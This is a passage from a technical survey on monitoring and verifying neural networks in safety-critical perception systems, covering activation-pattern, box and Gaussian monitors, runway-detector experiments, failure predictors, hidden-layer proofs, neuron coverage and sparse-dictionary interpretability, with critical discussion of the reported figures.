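Patterns don't record how strongly a neuron is on, so they miss the 9.0. The single box accepts the last image, in which all four neurons are at their maximum together, although no truck image produced that combination. The two boxes catch both the 9.0 and the last image, but they also reject the third image because one neuron is slightly active, which is probably harmless.

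Yahiaoui and colleagues turn the yes-or-no verdict into a score by counting how many values lie outside the nearest box. The image with the 9.0 scores 2 and the one with the trace scores 1, so an engineer can put the alarm threshold between them. The score ignores how far outside the box a value lies, so a first value of 2.1 would add as much as 9.0.

### What the early monitors caught

The 2018 results of Cheng and colleagues are now mostly of historical interest, but they show the trade-off clearly. Their first network misclassified 119 of 10,000 handwritten digits. The alarm counts below are converted from percentages.

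| Hamming distance | Alarms | Alarms on misclassified digits | Share of the 119 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Increasing the distance makes each alarm more likely to be correct but lets more errors through. The results look better for stop signs, where the monitor used 21 of a layer's 84 neurons, chosen for their influence on the output. Increasing the distance from 0 to 3 cut the share of images with an alarm from 33% to 4.6%, and 55% of the remaining alarms were on misclassified images. However, these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 240 images and six correct alarms out of 11, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 83% for the share of alarms that are correct.

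Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the monitor raises an alarm only when no correctly classified training image of that class came within the chosen distance. They expect this guarantee to make the monitor easier to certify. However, an alarm guarantees only that the image differs from the training set in this way, and for the digits at distance 0, nine in ten alarms were on images that the network had classified correctly.

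### Gaussian limits and guaranteed silence

A box depends on the most extreme training images, so one odd image widens it permanently. Gaussian monitors use the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each activation and accept values within, for example, $3\sigma$ of the mean. This range covers 99.7% of values in a normal distribution, but in a layer of 384 neurons, an ordinary image still has one value outside its limits on average. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a version that tolerates a few such values before raising an alarm. They also warn against assuming a normal distribution without evidence. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 89% of values lie within $3\sigma$ of the mean.

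Separate limits also miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how activations vary together, through their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$d(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

Suppose two activations have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. The pair (2, 2) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean, while (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, although each value in both pairs is within three standard deviations of its mean. Computing this distance requires an estimate of the whole covariance matrix, which has 73,920 distinct entries for 384 activations.

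None of these changes prevents false alarms caused by tiny differences in lighting. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered such alarms with a network that steers a vehicle around a laboratory race track. The solution uses interval calculations, a technique from verification, to find the range that each neuron could reach if every pixel of a training image changed by up to $\Delta$. The monitor stores the whole range for every training image. If such a change to truck A could switch on the second neuron, the monitor stores both 1010 and 1110. This guarantees that the monitor raises no alarm for any image within $\Delta$ of a training image.

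This cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At 20 images per second, that would be one false alarm every 40 seconds instead of every eight. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no rate. A drawback of the guarantee is that the monitor also raises no alarm when a change smaller than $\Delta$ makes the network steer off the track.

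### Unlike training is not the same as wrong

An image can be unlike the training data and still get a correct answer, as when a runway detector trained without snow finds a snowy runway. It can also look entirely ordinary and get a wrong one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore adopt a distinction from earlier work by Guerin and colleagues. The scope of a model $f$ is the set of inputs on which its output is acceptable,

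$$\mathcal D_f=\{x:\ f(x)\text{ is acceptably accurate}\},$$

and every other input is out-of-model-scope. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training data. Whether it is out-of-model-scope depends on the particular network, so two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes. Nobody can compute the scope in operation, because that would require the correct answer for every input.

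Dario and colleagues also use the term to sort monitors by the data they read. They call a monitor out-of-distribution if it reads only the input, and out-of-model-scope if it reads activations or outputs, because a strange activation can come from a strange image or from the network's poor handling of a normal one. The pattern, box and Gaussian monitors are therefore out-of-model-scope monitors, although most of their inventors present them as detectors of unfamiliar data. Dario and colleagues want them judged by whether their alarms coincide with errors.

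That is the right test, but a box is not an out-of-model-scope monitor in the original sense, because it records only activations that accompanied correct answers.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared all three kinds of monitor on a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their data came from LARD, a public collection of runway images made with Google Earth Studio. They kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 training images that were inside the operational design domain. They split the remaining images by runway, with 22 runways for training and five for validation, because images of the same runway are too similar to count as independent.

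The monitors work in sequence:

- The design-domain monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude. It rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles out or banks by more than 10 degrees.
- The input monitor computes an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects it if any of them is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The activation monitor is a box abstraction with clustering. It compares the activations behind each detected runway with those behind correct detections in training.

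The test set had 2,212 images, each showing one of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box whose intersection over union with the true box was below 0.7. The next table gives percentages of all images, except in the last column, which can be calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
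|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Activation | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Design domain + input | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Design domain + activation | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Input + activation | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues point out that the three monitors complement each other and together reject about half of the errors. But the monitors reject 41% of all images to do so, and rejecting 41% at random would remove 41% of the errors. An image that passes all three monitors has a 17.7% chance of being an error, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The input monitor alone is barely better than chance, and the activation monitor contributes most of the improvement.

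Judging the design-domain monitor this way is a little unfair, because its limits are a real requirement set in advance. An aircraft outside those limits should not use the detector, even if the detector's output is correct.

In another experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same test images in five ways at three strengths and left the position data unchanged. The weakest and strongest versions gave these results, again as percentages of all images.

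| Degradation | Errors without monitor | Input monitor: errors / correct results rejected | Activation monitor: errors / correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, weak | 28.1 | 23.8 / 57.2 | 6.6 / 8.5 |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5 | 60.5 / 39.5 | 20.4 / 9.8 |
| Defocus, weak | 24.6 | 7.3 / 26.7 | 5.5 / 8.2 |
| Defocus, strong | 61.6 | 61.6 / 38.4 | 13.0 / 15.4 |
| Fog, weak | 24.2 | 8.9 / 31.1 | 5.0 / 7.6 |
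| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 28.1 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, weak | 27.2 | 5.2 / 14.4 | 4.9 / 9.2 |
| Frosted blur, strong | 40.7 | 28.4 / 43.3 | 8.3 / 10.4 |
| Noise, weak | 31.9 | 31.9 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 11.4 |
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 |

The input monitor now accounts for most of the failures caught, largely because it rejects nearly all images under some conditions. In strong fog, it rejects 95% of the images, although the detector handles 71% of them correctly. Dario and colleagues accept these false alarms because such conditions are rare. With frosted blur of medium strength, however, the detector fails on 38.6% of images, and the monitor catches less than a sixth of these failures.

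The activation monitor performs worst under strong noise, where it is needed most. At that noise level it misses 94% of the errors, and the detector is less likely to be wrong on an image the monitor rejects than on one it accepts. This is probably because the monitor examines only the activations behind detected runways. If noise hides the runway and the detector returns nothing, the monitor has no activations to compare with its boxes and raises no alarm. Dario and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar images should be filtered out before the activation monitor runs, and that all these monitors still reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

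### Learning from missed objects

A monitor can learn from labelled failures instead of recording what correct answers look like. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on images labelled by whether the object detector YOLOv8 had missed a person. The monitor combines the detector's activations with a vector from DINO, a general vision model, and gives a low score if the two do not fit together.

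Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. Three methods that look for unfamiliar activations raised this only to between 65.1% and 65.5% among the images they accepted. The trained monitor, with its false-alarm rate set to 5%, raised it to 84.5%. In telling images with a missed person from the rest, the trained monitor had an AUC of 0.93, while the other three methods reached at most 0.54, barely better than guessing. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity and error are different things, at least on familiar kinds of image.

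Part of the gain may come from recognising crowds, since an image with ten people is far more likely to contain a missed person than an image with one. The advantage shrinks on drawings, tattoos, bad weather and other unusual images. On these, the detector found 29.1% of people on average without a monitor and 34.2% in the images that the trained monitor accepted. A monitor that compared activations with their nearest neighbours in the training data, without using failure labels, reached 32.8%.

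*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) checks whether a lidar detector has missed any road users within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. For every channel of two hidden layers, it computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activations. A small network then processes these 1,920 numbers from the latest four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. This adds only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time spent extracting the activations.

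The four frames gave an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. The detector's confidence gave only 0.436, below the 0.5 expected by chance, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, including some that the detector detects with high confidence. A driver would notice the number of false alarms rather than the AUC.

| Share of frames with a miss that trigger an alarm | Share of faultless frames that trigger one |
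|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

The test recordings have two labelled frames per second, so catching 80% of the misses means about one false alarm every second. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend combining TRIM with other signals rather than using it alone as an alarm. They also found that the choice of layer mattered more than the number of layers. Early and middle layers were the most informative, and adding a late one made the results worse.

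These two monitors come closer to checking a requirement than a box does. A safety engineer would write a requirement like "Do not miss anyone in the car's path", and the labels record whether the detector complied. However, the monitors only estimate compliance, and they learned to do so from known failures.

### Proofs that start at a hidden layer

A record of activations can be more useful as part of a proof. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied a network from Audi that takes a camera image and returns the next waypoint for the car. One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Checking whether a waypoint is far to the left only requires comparing numbers, but the condition that the road bends to the right has the grounding problem. The network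 was also far too large to verify starting from the pixels.

They solved both problems by starting near the output. People labelled training images by whether the road bends right, and a small classifier $h$ learned to predict the label from the activations $v$ of a late layer. From the training images they also recorded the lowest and highest value, $m_i$ and $M_i$, of each neuron in that layer. The verifier then looks for a vector with

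$$m_i\le v_i\le M_i\ \text{for all }i,\qquad h(v)=1,\qquad g(v)\ \text{far left},$$

where $g$ stands for the remaining layers. If no such vector exists, the network meets the requirement for every image whose activations stay within the recorded ranges and whose bend the classifier recognises. The early layers, which make up most of the network, do not appear in the problem at all.

The proof assumes that the values stay within the recorded ranges. The car has to check this while driving, using a simple comparison, and if a value leaves its range, the proof no longer applies. The ranges do not define correct behaviour, because the requirement comes from outside the network.

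Plain ranges were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons' activations. For example, if two activations each range from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 on their difference excludes 81% of the area that the ranges allow. Cheng and colleagues could prove that the network never suggests steering far left in a right bend, but not that it never suggests driving straight on, which is a more realistic mistake. They suspect that the reason is a flaw in the network itself.

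The classifier is the weak point, because if it fails to recognise a bend, the proof does not cover that image and the range check raises no alarm. Cheng and colleagues express this as a guarantee with probability $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the share of all images that show a right bend the classifier misses. This can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. If 10% of images show right bends and the classifier misses 2% of those, the guarantee is 99.8% over all images but 98% over the bends, the only images the requirement is about.

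Some conditions could not be used. A classifier for vehicles in adjacent lanes performed barely better than chance, apparently because the late layers no longer contained that information. Starting verification at an earlier layer would preserve more of it but leave more of the network to verify. All the data came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, so the ranges and the classifier reflect only that road.

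### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, go further and use the record itself as the specification. They object that the usual robustness proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of known images. In the 2021 verification competition, the largest neighbourhood for handwritten digits allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two images of the same digit differ by more than that in at least one pixel, so proofs around all the training images would not cover any new image.

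Their alternative is a pattern of on and off neurons shared by the images of a class. A neuron must be on if at least a fraction $\delta$ of the training images of that class switch it on, and off if at least a fraction $\delta$ leave it off. All other neurons can be either on or off. Lowering $\delta$ fixes more neurons, so fewer images follow the pattern. They counted the following test images for the digit 1 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons.

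| $\delta$ | Ones that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With $\delta=0.99$, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1. The proof covers 84% of the unseen 1s, compared with none for the small neighbourhoods. Geng and colleagues cautiously suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1.

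This is an odd definition, because the proof shows only that the pattern leads to the answer "1", not that an image with the pattern shows a 1. If someone alters an 8 until it produces the pattern, the network is guaranteed to get it wrong. A network trained on mislabelled digits would have patterns too, and the same kind of proof would succeed for them. For the 959 test images, running the network would also show that it answers "1". The proof does show that these neurons are enough to determine the network's answer, but the evidence that the answer is right still comes from the labels.

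The pattern can also be combined with a neighbourhood. Geng and colleagues studied seven digits from the competition that the network was known to misclassify after small changes. They proved that no change of up to 0.05 fools the network if the changed image still produces the pattern of its class. The harmful changes still exist but produce a different pattern, so the system is protected only if a monitor checks the pattern in operation and a safe response follows when the check fails.

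### Finding a minimal pattern

Many of the fixed neurons are unnecessary for the proof. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for patterns from which no further neuron can be freed. Suppose, for example, that the pattern is 1010 and the network answers "truck" if $a_1-a_2>0$. The first neuron must stay fixed because freeing it would allow $a_1=0$, and the proof would fail. The second must also stay fixed, because otherwise $a_2$ could exceed $a_1$. The third and fourth do not affect the answer, so the procedure frees both. The resulting pattern, 10 followed by two free neurons, covers four patterns instead of one.

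This takes one call to the verifier per neuron. A faster variant frees random groups of neurons at once. Another compares the pattern with those of adversarial examples (images altered to fool the network) and keeps only the neurons whose states differ. The results for the digit 1 show how much each variant saves.

| Method | Fixed neurons | Verifier calls | Test ones covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
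| One neuron at a time | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| Random groups | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

The original pattern covers 70% here but 84% in the 2022 paper, although both used $\delta=0.99$ and the same type of network. A "minimal" pattern may not be quite minimal, because the procedure keeps a neuron fixed whenever the verifier reaches its five-minute limit.

A minimal pattern has higher coverage than the original, but it is probably a weaker monitor because it ignores neurons whose unusual state might have been a warning. The table does not show this drawback. Freeing every neuron that does not affect the answer moves the pattern closer to the condition "the network answers 1", which is trivially sufficient and covers every 1 that the network classifies correctly. A minimal pattern is still useful for finding out which neurons an answer depends on.

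VGG-19, an image classifier, was too large for the verifier, so Geng and colleagues could test the patterns but not verify them. Both the original and the reduced patterns rejected all the adversarial examples generated for the test. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about other attacks because the test used the same two kinds of attack that had helped to choose the neurons.

### Neuron coverage

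Engineers can also use activation records to judge whether a set of tests is large and varied enough. The aviation standard DO-178C requires them to measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, since tests can't reveal errors in code they never run. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks by measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input switches on.

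The analogy with code coverage is weak. A line of code is untested if it has not run, but a network uses every neuron for every image, and even a neuron that stays off affects the result. Faults also rarely sit in a single neuron. In the truck example, images A and C together switch on all four neurons, so two tests reach 100% coverage after trying only two of 16 patterns. Counting patterns instead of neurons would be stricter, but a large network has far too many patterns for any test set to cover.

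Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by generating test images with and without an incentive to raise coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a more lopsided mix of predicted classes. High coverage is therefore no evidence that testing has been adequate, and engineers who aim for it may end up with worse tests.

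Activations can still help decide which real images to label first. In the 2018 experiment with digits, the network misclassified 10.7% of the images whose pattern was new and 0.4% of the others. Of the 10,000 images, 766 had new patterns. Labeling those would have revealed 82 of the 119 errors, compared with about nine for the same number of images chosen at random.

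## Sparse features as evidence about a runway detector

Sparse dictionary learning searches the activations for recurring directions, and people then work out what each direction responds to. Unlike concept models, it needs no named concepts or labelled examples.

With EASA's guidance in mind, Valentin and colleagues used this method to test whether their runway detector relies mostly on content and little on style. Content means runway structure, such as edges and threshold markings, and style means haze, colour grading or the textures of one simulator.

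### Eight directions out of 512

The dictionary is a list of 512 directions $d_1,\dots,d_{512}$, and the algorithm approximates each patch's vector $z$ of 384 activations by a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$z\approx x_1d_1+x_2d_2+\dots+x_{512}d_{512},\qquad\text{with at most 8 of the } x_j \text{ nonzero.}$$

Neither the directions nor the weights are known at the start. With the patch vectors as the columns of a matrix $Z$, the directions as the columns of $D$ and the weights in $X$, the task is

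$$\min_{D,X}\ \lVert Z-DX\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{with at most 8 nonzero entries in each column of } X,$$

where the norm adds up the squared errors of all entries. The limit of eight is essential. Without it, any 384 independent directions could reproduce every vector exactly, and there would be no reason to prefer a set that people can interpret.

The algorithm, K-SVD, alternates between two steps. First, it holds the directions fixed and finds the weights by matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best matches the vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats with the remainder. Then it adjusts the directions to reduce the remaining error. Valentin and colleagues used a faster version that handles the data in batches, from their earlier *DB-KSVD* (2025).

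The earlier network with two activations shows how matching pursuit works and how it can go wrong. Scaled to length 1, its direction for blue sky is (0.6, 0.8) and its direction for haze is (0.8, −0.6). We add a third direction, (1, 0), for runway edges. An image with sky at strength 5 and an edge at strength 1 gives the vector (4, 4). Sky is the best match, at 5.6, and subtracting it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is 0.8 times the haze direction. The sum of 5.6 sky and 0.8 haze reproduces the vector exactly, but it includes haze that isn't in the image and omits the runway edge.

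Such mix-ups are less likely with 384 activations, because 512 directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another. But a small reconstruction error does not prove that the network uses those directions.

Background patches outnumber the relevant ones by almost a hundred to one, so Valentin and colleagues fitted the dictionary only to the four patches in each test image with the most weight in the corner estimates, plus one vector that summarises the whole image. The dictionary reproduced over 90% of the variance in vectors selected this way. The team then used it to code all 12 million patches.

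### Sorting the directions into content and style

Valentin and colleagues reasoned that a direction for runway edges should be active about equally often in images from all four of the detector's sources, while a direction for one simulator's grass should be active mainly in that simulator's images. For each direction, they computed the share of each source's patches on which it was active, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. A low ratio means the direction was active about equally often in all four sources.

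| Direction | Active in source 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% / 2.1% / 1.9% / 2.0% | 0.04 |
| B | 7.5% / 0.2% / 0.2% / 0.1% | 1.6 |

Directions with below-median variation count as content and the others as style. This rule avoids a hand-picked threshold, but it labels half of the directions as content even if the network has learned only style.

A direction that is independent of the source may also not be about runways. Sky and horizon appear in all four sources, though Valentin and colleagues accept the horizon as relevant to the task. They note that if all four sources show only clear skies, a direction that depends on clear skies would pass as content. The detector could then pass the test and still fail in cloud.

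They checked the labels by displaying the patches that most strongly activate four content directions and four style directions, from what they describe as a slightly curated set. The content directions responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style directions to textures and rendering artefacts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can also find patterns in the inputs that most strongly activate random directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated parts of a language model. The participants found one for 80% of the model's own activations and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences.

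### What 82% reliance means

The detector's final step is simple enough to split into contributions. The logit for corner $k$ is $w_k\cdot z$, and since $z$ is approximately a sum, each direction adds $x_j\,(w_k\cdot d_j)$ to it. Valentin and colleagues therefore score the detector's reliance on direction $j$ as

$$\text{score}_j=\lVert Wd_j\rVert\times\text{average of }|x_j|,$$

where $Wd_j$ lists the direction's effects on the four corners and the average covers all patches. Dividing the total for content directions by the total for all directions gives the share of reliance on content. They computed it for the detector, which started from the general vision network DINOv2, and for a copy trained from scratch. The figures are averages over five training runs.

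| Network | Reliance on content | Mean error in training (pixels) | Mean test error | Median test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82% | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| From scratch | 80% | 1.7 | 7.4 | 3.2 |

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the two shares are statistically indistinguishable and cannot explain the gap in test error. This is more of a problem because both networks fit the training images about equally well, so they differ in how well they generalise to new images. Reliance on content should ensure good generalisation, but a check intended to identify networks that generalise badly gave almost the same result for both.

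It is also unclear what to compare 82% with. A random split would give content about 50%, but directions that are active more often get higher scores, and those that occur in all four sources are probably active more often than those found in only one. With eight directions per patch, the average direction is active on 1.6% of patches. If content directions were active on 2.5% of patches and style directions on 0.6%, content would account for about 80% of the total even if the final step treated all directions alike. Repeating the calculation with random weights $w_k$ would provide a suitable baseline. So would a detector trained to rely on a planted cue, like the traffic-sign networks with coloured rectangles.

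Other errors can make the score too high or too low. Softmax depends only on the differences between patches' logits, so it turns logits of 7, 6 and 5 into the same shares as 2, 1 and 0. An even haze that adds 5 to every logit would therefore raise the measured reliance on style without moving the corners.

The score also leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce, which is up to a tenth of the variance even in the most relevant patches. A small component can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model in which one component made up 6 to 7% of the variance in the vectors for various concepts. Swapping it for another concept's component brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping everything else.

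A more direct test, which Valentin and colleagues leave for future work, would remove the style directions from the patch vectors, recompute the corners and measure how many pixels they move. A limit on that movement can be justified by its effect on the aircraft's computed position. Nobody has derived a comparable limit for reliance, so we can't say whether 18% reliance on style is acceptable.

### A monitor with 34 directions

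Valentin and colleagues also use the dictionary to monitor the detector in operation. For each image, a program averages the patch vectors, giving more weight to the patches that determine the corners. It codes this average with at most eight directions and records only whether each direction is active ($a_j=1$) or not ($a_j=0$). The estimated probability that the detector can handle the image is

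$$\hat p=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{j=1}^{512}\beta_ja_j\Bigr),\qquad b\le 0,\quad \beta_j\ge 0,$$

with the same function $\sigma$ as in the concept models. Because of the signs, the monitor distrusts an image by default, and each active direction can only raise the probability. With $b=-2$ and three relevant directions of weight 1.5, for instance, the probability is 0.12 if none is active, 0.73 if two are and 0.92 if all three are.

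A penalty on the weights during training sets most of them to zero. At the setting that Valentin and colleagues highlight, about 34 directions keep a nonzero weight. On images held back from this training, the monitor reached an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.96, which means a random acceptable image gets a higher score than a random unacceptable one 96% of the time.

Even with that figure, choosing a threshold would be difficult. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 1% of the acceptable images would catch only about 56% of the unacceptable ones. Catching 95% would mean rejecting about 20% of the acceptable images.

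The "unacceptable" images were crops from the same photographs and renderings, chosen so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The monitor therefore learned to detect whether a runway is in view. This is useful because the detector depends on a separate program to find the runway and crop the image around it. If that program chose the wrong place, the detector would receive a similar crop and still return four corners.

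However, the acceptable images were the ordinary test images, including those on which the detector was far off, so the monitor was trained to accept those too. This is because Valentin and colleagues define an image as out-of-model-scope if its activations lack the content features the detector relies on. The definition that Dario and colleagues adopt depends instead on whether the output is acceptable.

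Parallel runways show how much the two definitions can differ. Airports that have them supply about 64% of the images, and a small coloured block in the corner of each such image marks which runway the detector should locate: red for left, green for centre and blue for right. If the detector confuses red with blue, it locates the corners of a real runway. All the runway features are active, so the monitor would not raise an alarm, even though the aircraft is heading for the wrong runway. Measuring how often the monitor catches errors would require comparing its scores with the pixel errors on images that do contain the runway.

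On average, 78% of the selected directions count as content, well above the 50% expected from a random choice. Both groups of images come from the same four sources, so a direction that only identifies a source would not help to separate them. The remaining style directions therefore probably respond to runways as they appear in images from one or two sources, which suggests that some directions labelled "style" are partly about content.

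### Does a dictionary list the network's features?

The method assumes that the 512 directions correspond to things the network itself distinguishes. The usual reason for expecting more directions than activations is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions then overlap, so reading one also picks up some of the others, but this interference is small if only a few features are present at once.

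Shi and colleagues list the assumptions behind recovering such features. Each feature must be a single direction, few may be active at once, one layer must contain the whole feature, and the data must determine the directions uniquely. Experiments cast doubt on several of these assumptions. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and a dictionary may split such a curved feature among many directions, each covering a small part of it.

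Searching for a sparse description can also create divisions that are not in the data. Shi and colleagues recount an example in which the data consist of two clusters of points. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed directions still scores better than the best dictionary of two, because its combined penalty for errors and active directions is lower.

A more serious problem for the runway monitor is absorption. Suppose a patch with a threshold marking always contains runway surface too. The dictionary can represent the patch with one direction for "surface" and another for "marking", which uses two of the eight places, or with a single direction equal to their sum, which uses one. If it uses the single direction, the direction for "surface" is inactive on exactly the patches where a marking is visible. Shi and colleagues derive this effect for sparse autoencoders, small networks trained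 to find similar dictionaries. They also describe a case in a language model where a direction for words beginning with S was inactive on "short" because a direction for that word also represented its first letter.

Valentin and colleagues consider it an advantage that their monitor can show which content features are missing, while a distance-based monitor only indicates that something is unusual. But with absorption, a direction can be inactive either because the feature is absent or because another direction represents it.

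Retraining a dictionary from a different random start can also produce different directions. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) measured this on the DINOv2 family, from which the runway detector comes. For a common type of sparse autoencoder, the directions of two dictionaries had an average cosine of only about 0.5, even when matched as well as possible. Older methods of dictionary learning, the family that includes K-SVD, were more stable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives more favourable figures for a larger DINOv2 network, with agreement scores from 0.67 to 0.90 for five types of autoencoder at one dictionary size. The two studies use different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

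An unstable dictionary can still be meaningful. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared dictionaries for a trained language model with dictionaries for the same model with random weights. Many directions reappeared between runs for the trained model and hardly any did for the random one, although directions that do not reappear can still have plausible explanations. Shi and colleagues add that unstable directions often lie within a subspace that does reappear, so the algorithm divides the same information differently in each run.

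This affects some claims about the runway detector more than others. The 82% share varied by about five percentage points across the five runs, so a claim about the total seems fairly repeatable. But a claim that names particular directions, such as the 34 in the monitor, needs evidence that they reappear when someone retrains the detector. Valentin and colleagues leave that analysis to future work, along with specifying which directions should count as content.

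### Are single neurons already readable?

There would be less need for a dictionary if individual neurons had clear meanings. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argued that most of them do. Its author, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the opposite view. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs.

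The evidence from image networks is closer to the runway problem. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If this holds more widely, engineers could make a network easier to check by choosing a suitable architecture.

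The percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". People may count this as one job if they know the history and as two if they see only the examples. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a precise score.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, tested a narrower claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what activates a neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron adds the name "John" for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer, so its activations seem unrelated if one ignores its output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

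*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, because a description like "aviation" would pass even if the neuron responded only to runways. Switching off the weakest 92% of activations in the part of the model the paper examined raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

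inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that last measurement on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron has a one-line description, nobody can review 286,000 of them for a single word. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand at less than 0.01%. That is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because describing a neuron is much easier than explaining how thousands of them produce an answer.

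The dispute does not directly contradict Valentin and colleagues' assumption about the 384 activations in a patch vector, because Cammarata's neurons are a different kind of unit. They are inside each layer of a language model, and an active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total. The patch vector is the corresponding total in the runway detector. A single entry of the total can therefore combine contributions from neurons with different functions, even if each neuron has only one.

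Engineers could apply the four-source test to those inner neurons instead of to a learned dictionary. The neurons are already part of the network, so this would avoid training a dictionary, which can produce different features on each run and leaves an unexplained remainder. But the neurons account for only part of the total, because the attention mechanism, which moves information between patches, also adds to it. The test's other weaknesses, including the median split and the missing baseline, would remain.

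Supervised methods are usually better than neurons or dictionaries at detecting a property that someone can name in advance. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons recognised harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shi and colleagues report a comparison on 500 concepts in which supervised methods also outperformed the directions found by sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries and neurons are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label, such as a grass texture in the simulator that influences where the detector places a runway corner.

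## Probes on the hidden states of language models

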